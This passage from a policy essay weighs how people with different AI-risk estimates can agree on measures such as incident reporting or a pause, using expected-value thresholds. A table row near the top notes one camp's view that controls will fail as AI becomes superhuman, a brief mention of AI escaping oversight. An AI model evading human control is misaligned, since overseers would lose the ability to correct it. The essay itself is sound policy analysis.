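| What happens when AI automates AI research? | Abilities improve explosively | Other limits, such as a lack of real-world data, slow it down |
| How much do test scores tell us about real work? | Some are important evidence | Much less, and people will remain better at many jobs for at least 50 years |
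| Can people control a very capable AI without solving alignment? | They expect controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman | Other controls will help manage its effects |

There may already be less agreement on the forecasts than on the policies. In the essay, all the authors thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but the *AI 2027* authors agreed "only barely". By November 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland's group expected an AI that could replace a firm's human researchers in 2027. An argument for independent auditors doesn't depend on which date is right.

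### At what probability does a policy pay?

A simple calculation shows how far shared policies can reach. Suppose a catastrophe would be a loss of 100, in whatever units we use to measure the costs of policy. A policy is worth adopting if the expected loss it prevents exceeds its cost, which happens when:

probability of catastrophe > cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × 100)

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units. A rule that makes firms report incidents might cost 0.01 units and remove 2% of the risk, so it would be worth adopting if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.01 ÷ 2, or 0.5%. A long pause in AI development might cost 2 units and remove 30% of the risk, so it would be worth adopting if the probability is above 2 ÷ 30, or about 6.7%.

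| Estimate of the risk | Loss prevented by the reporting rule (cost 0.01) | Loss prevented by the pause (cost 2) | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.03 | Neither |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.3 | The rule only |
| 20% | 0.4 | 6 | Both |

The people who put the risk at 1% and 20% can therefore both support the reporting rule, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 20. They can't agree on the pause. The person who puts the risk at 0.1% has no reason to support either policy.

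That person might still vote for the rule for a different reason. If incident reports also helped to catch ordinary fraud and faulty products, an added benefit of just over 0.008 would be enough. Agreement can also disappear if the rule turns out to cost more, say 0.05. Its benefit would then exceed its cost only at probabilities above 2.5%, so the person at 1% would withdraw their support.

The result also depends on values. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations might set the harm of a catastrophe at 10,000. Both thresholds would then be 100 times lower, and even someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should support the pause. People who agree on every fact can therefore still disagree about a pause, and people with very different risk estimates can reach the same conclusion.

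### Does such agreement hide the real dispute?

A concerned person can object that the shared policy, the reporting rule, only lowers a 20% risk to 19.6%. If both sides announce it together, the public may think the matter is settled, and politicians may lose interest in stronger measures. A sceptic can object that the rule creates an agency and alarming reports, which campaigners will use to demand the pause that the sceptic rejects.

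A joint statement may leave out the most important questions. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes six of their theses. Two of these are that society can give speculative risks a lower priority and that it shouldn't prepare for dangers that aren't immediate enough. Anyone deciding whether to pause AI development has to take a side on both.

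This is a good objection to an agreement presented as the whole answer. It is weaker against the joint essay, whose authors state their differences next to the shared points and say they are working on measurements that would show which future is arriving.

The parties to a reporting rule could do something similar by writing down which findings would change their position on a pause. To support a pause, the person at 1% would need evidence about seven times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. To stop supporting one, the person at 20% would need evidence about three and a half times as likely if the danger isn't real as if it is. Before the first reports come in, they could agree on what would count as evidence that strong and set a date to review the results together.
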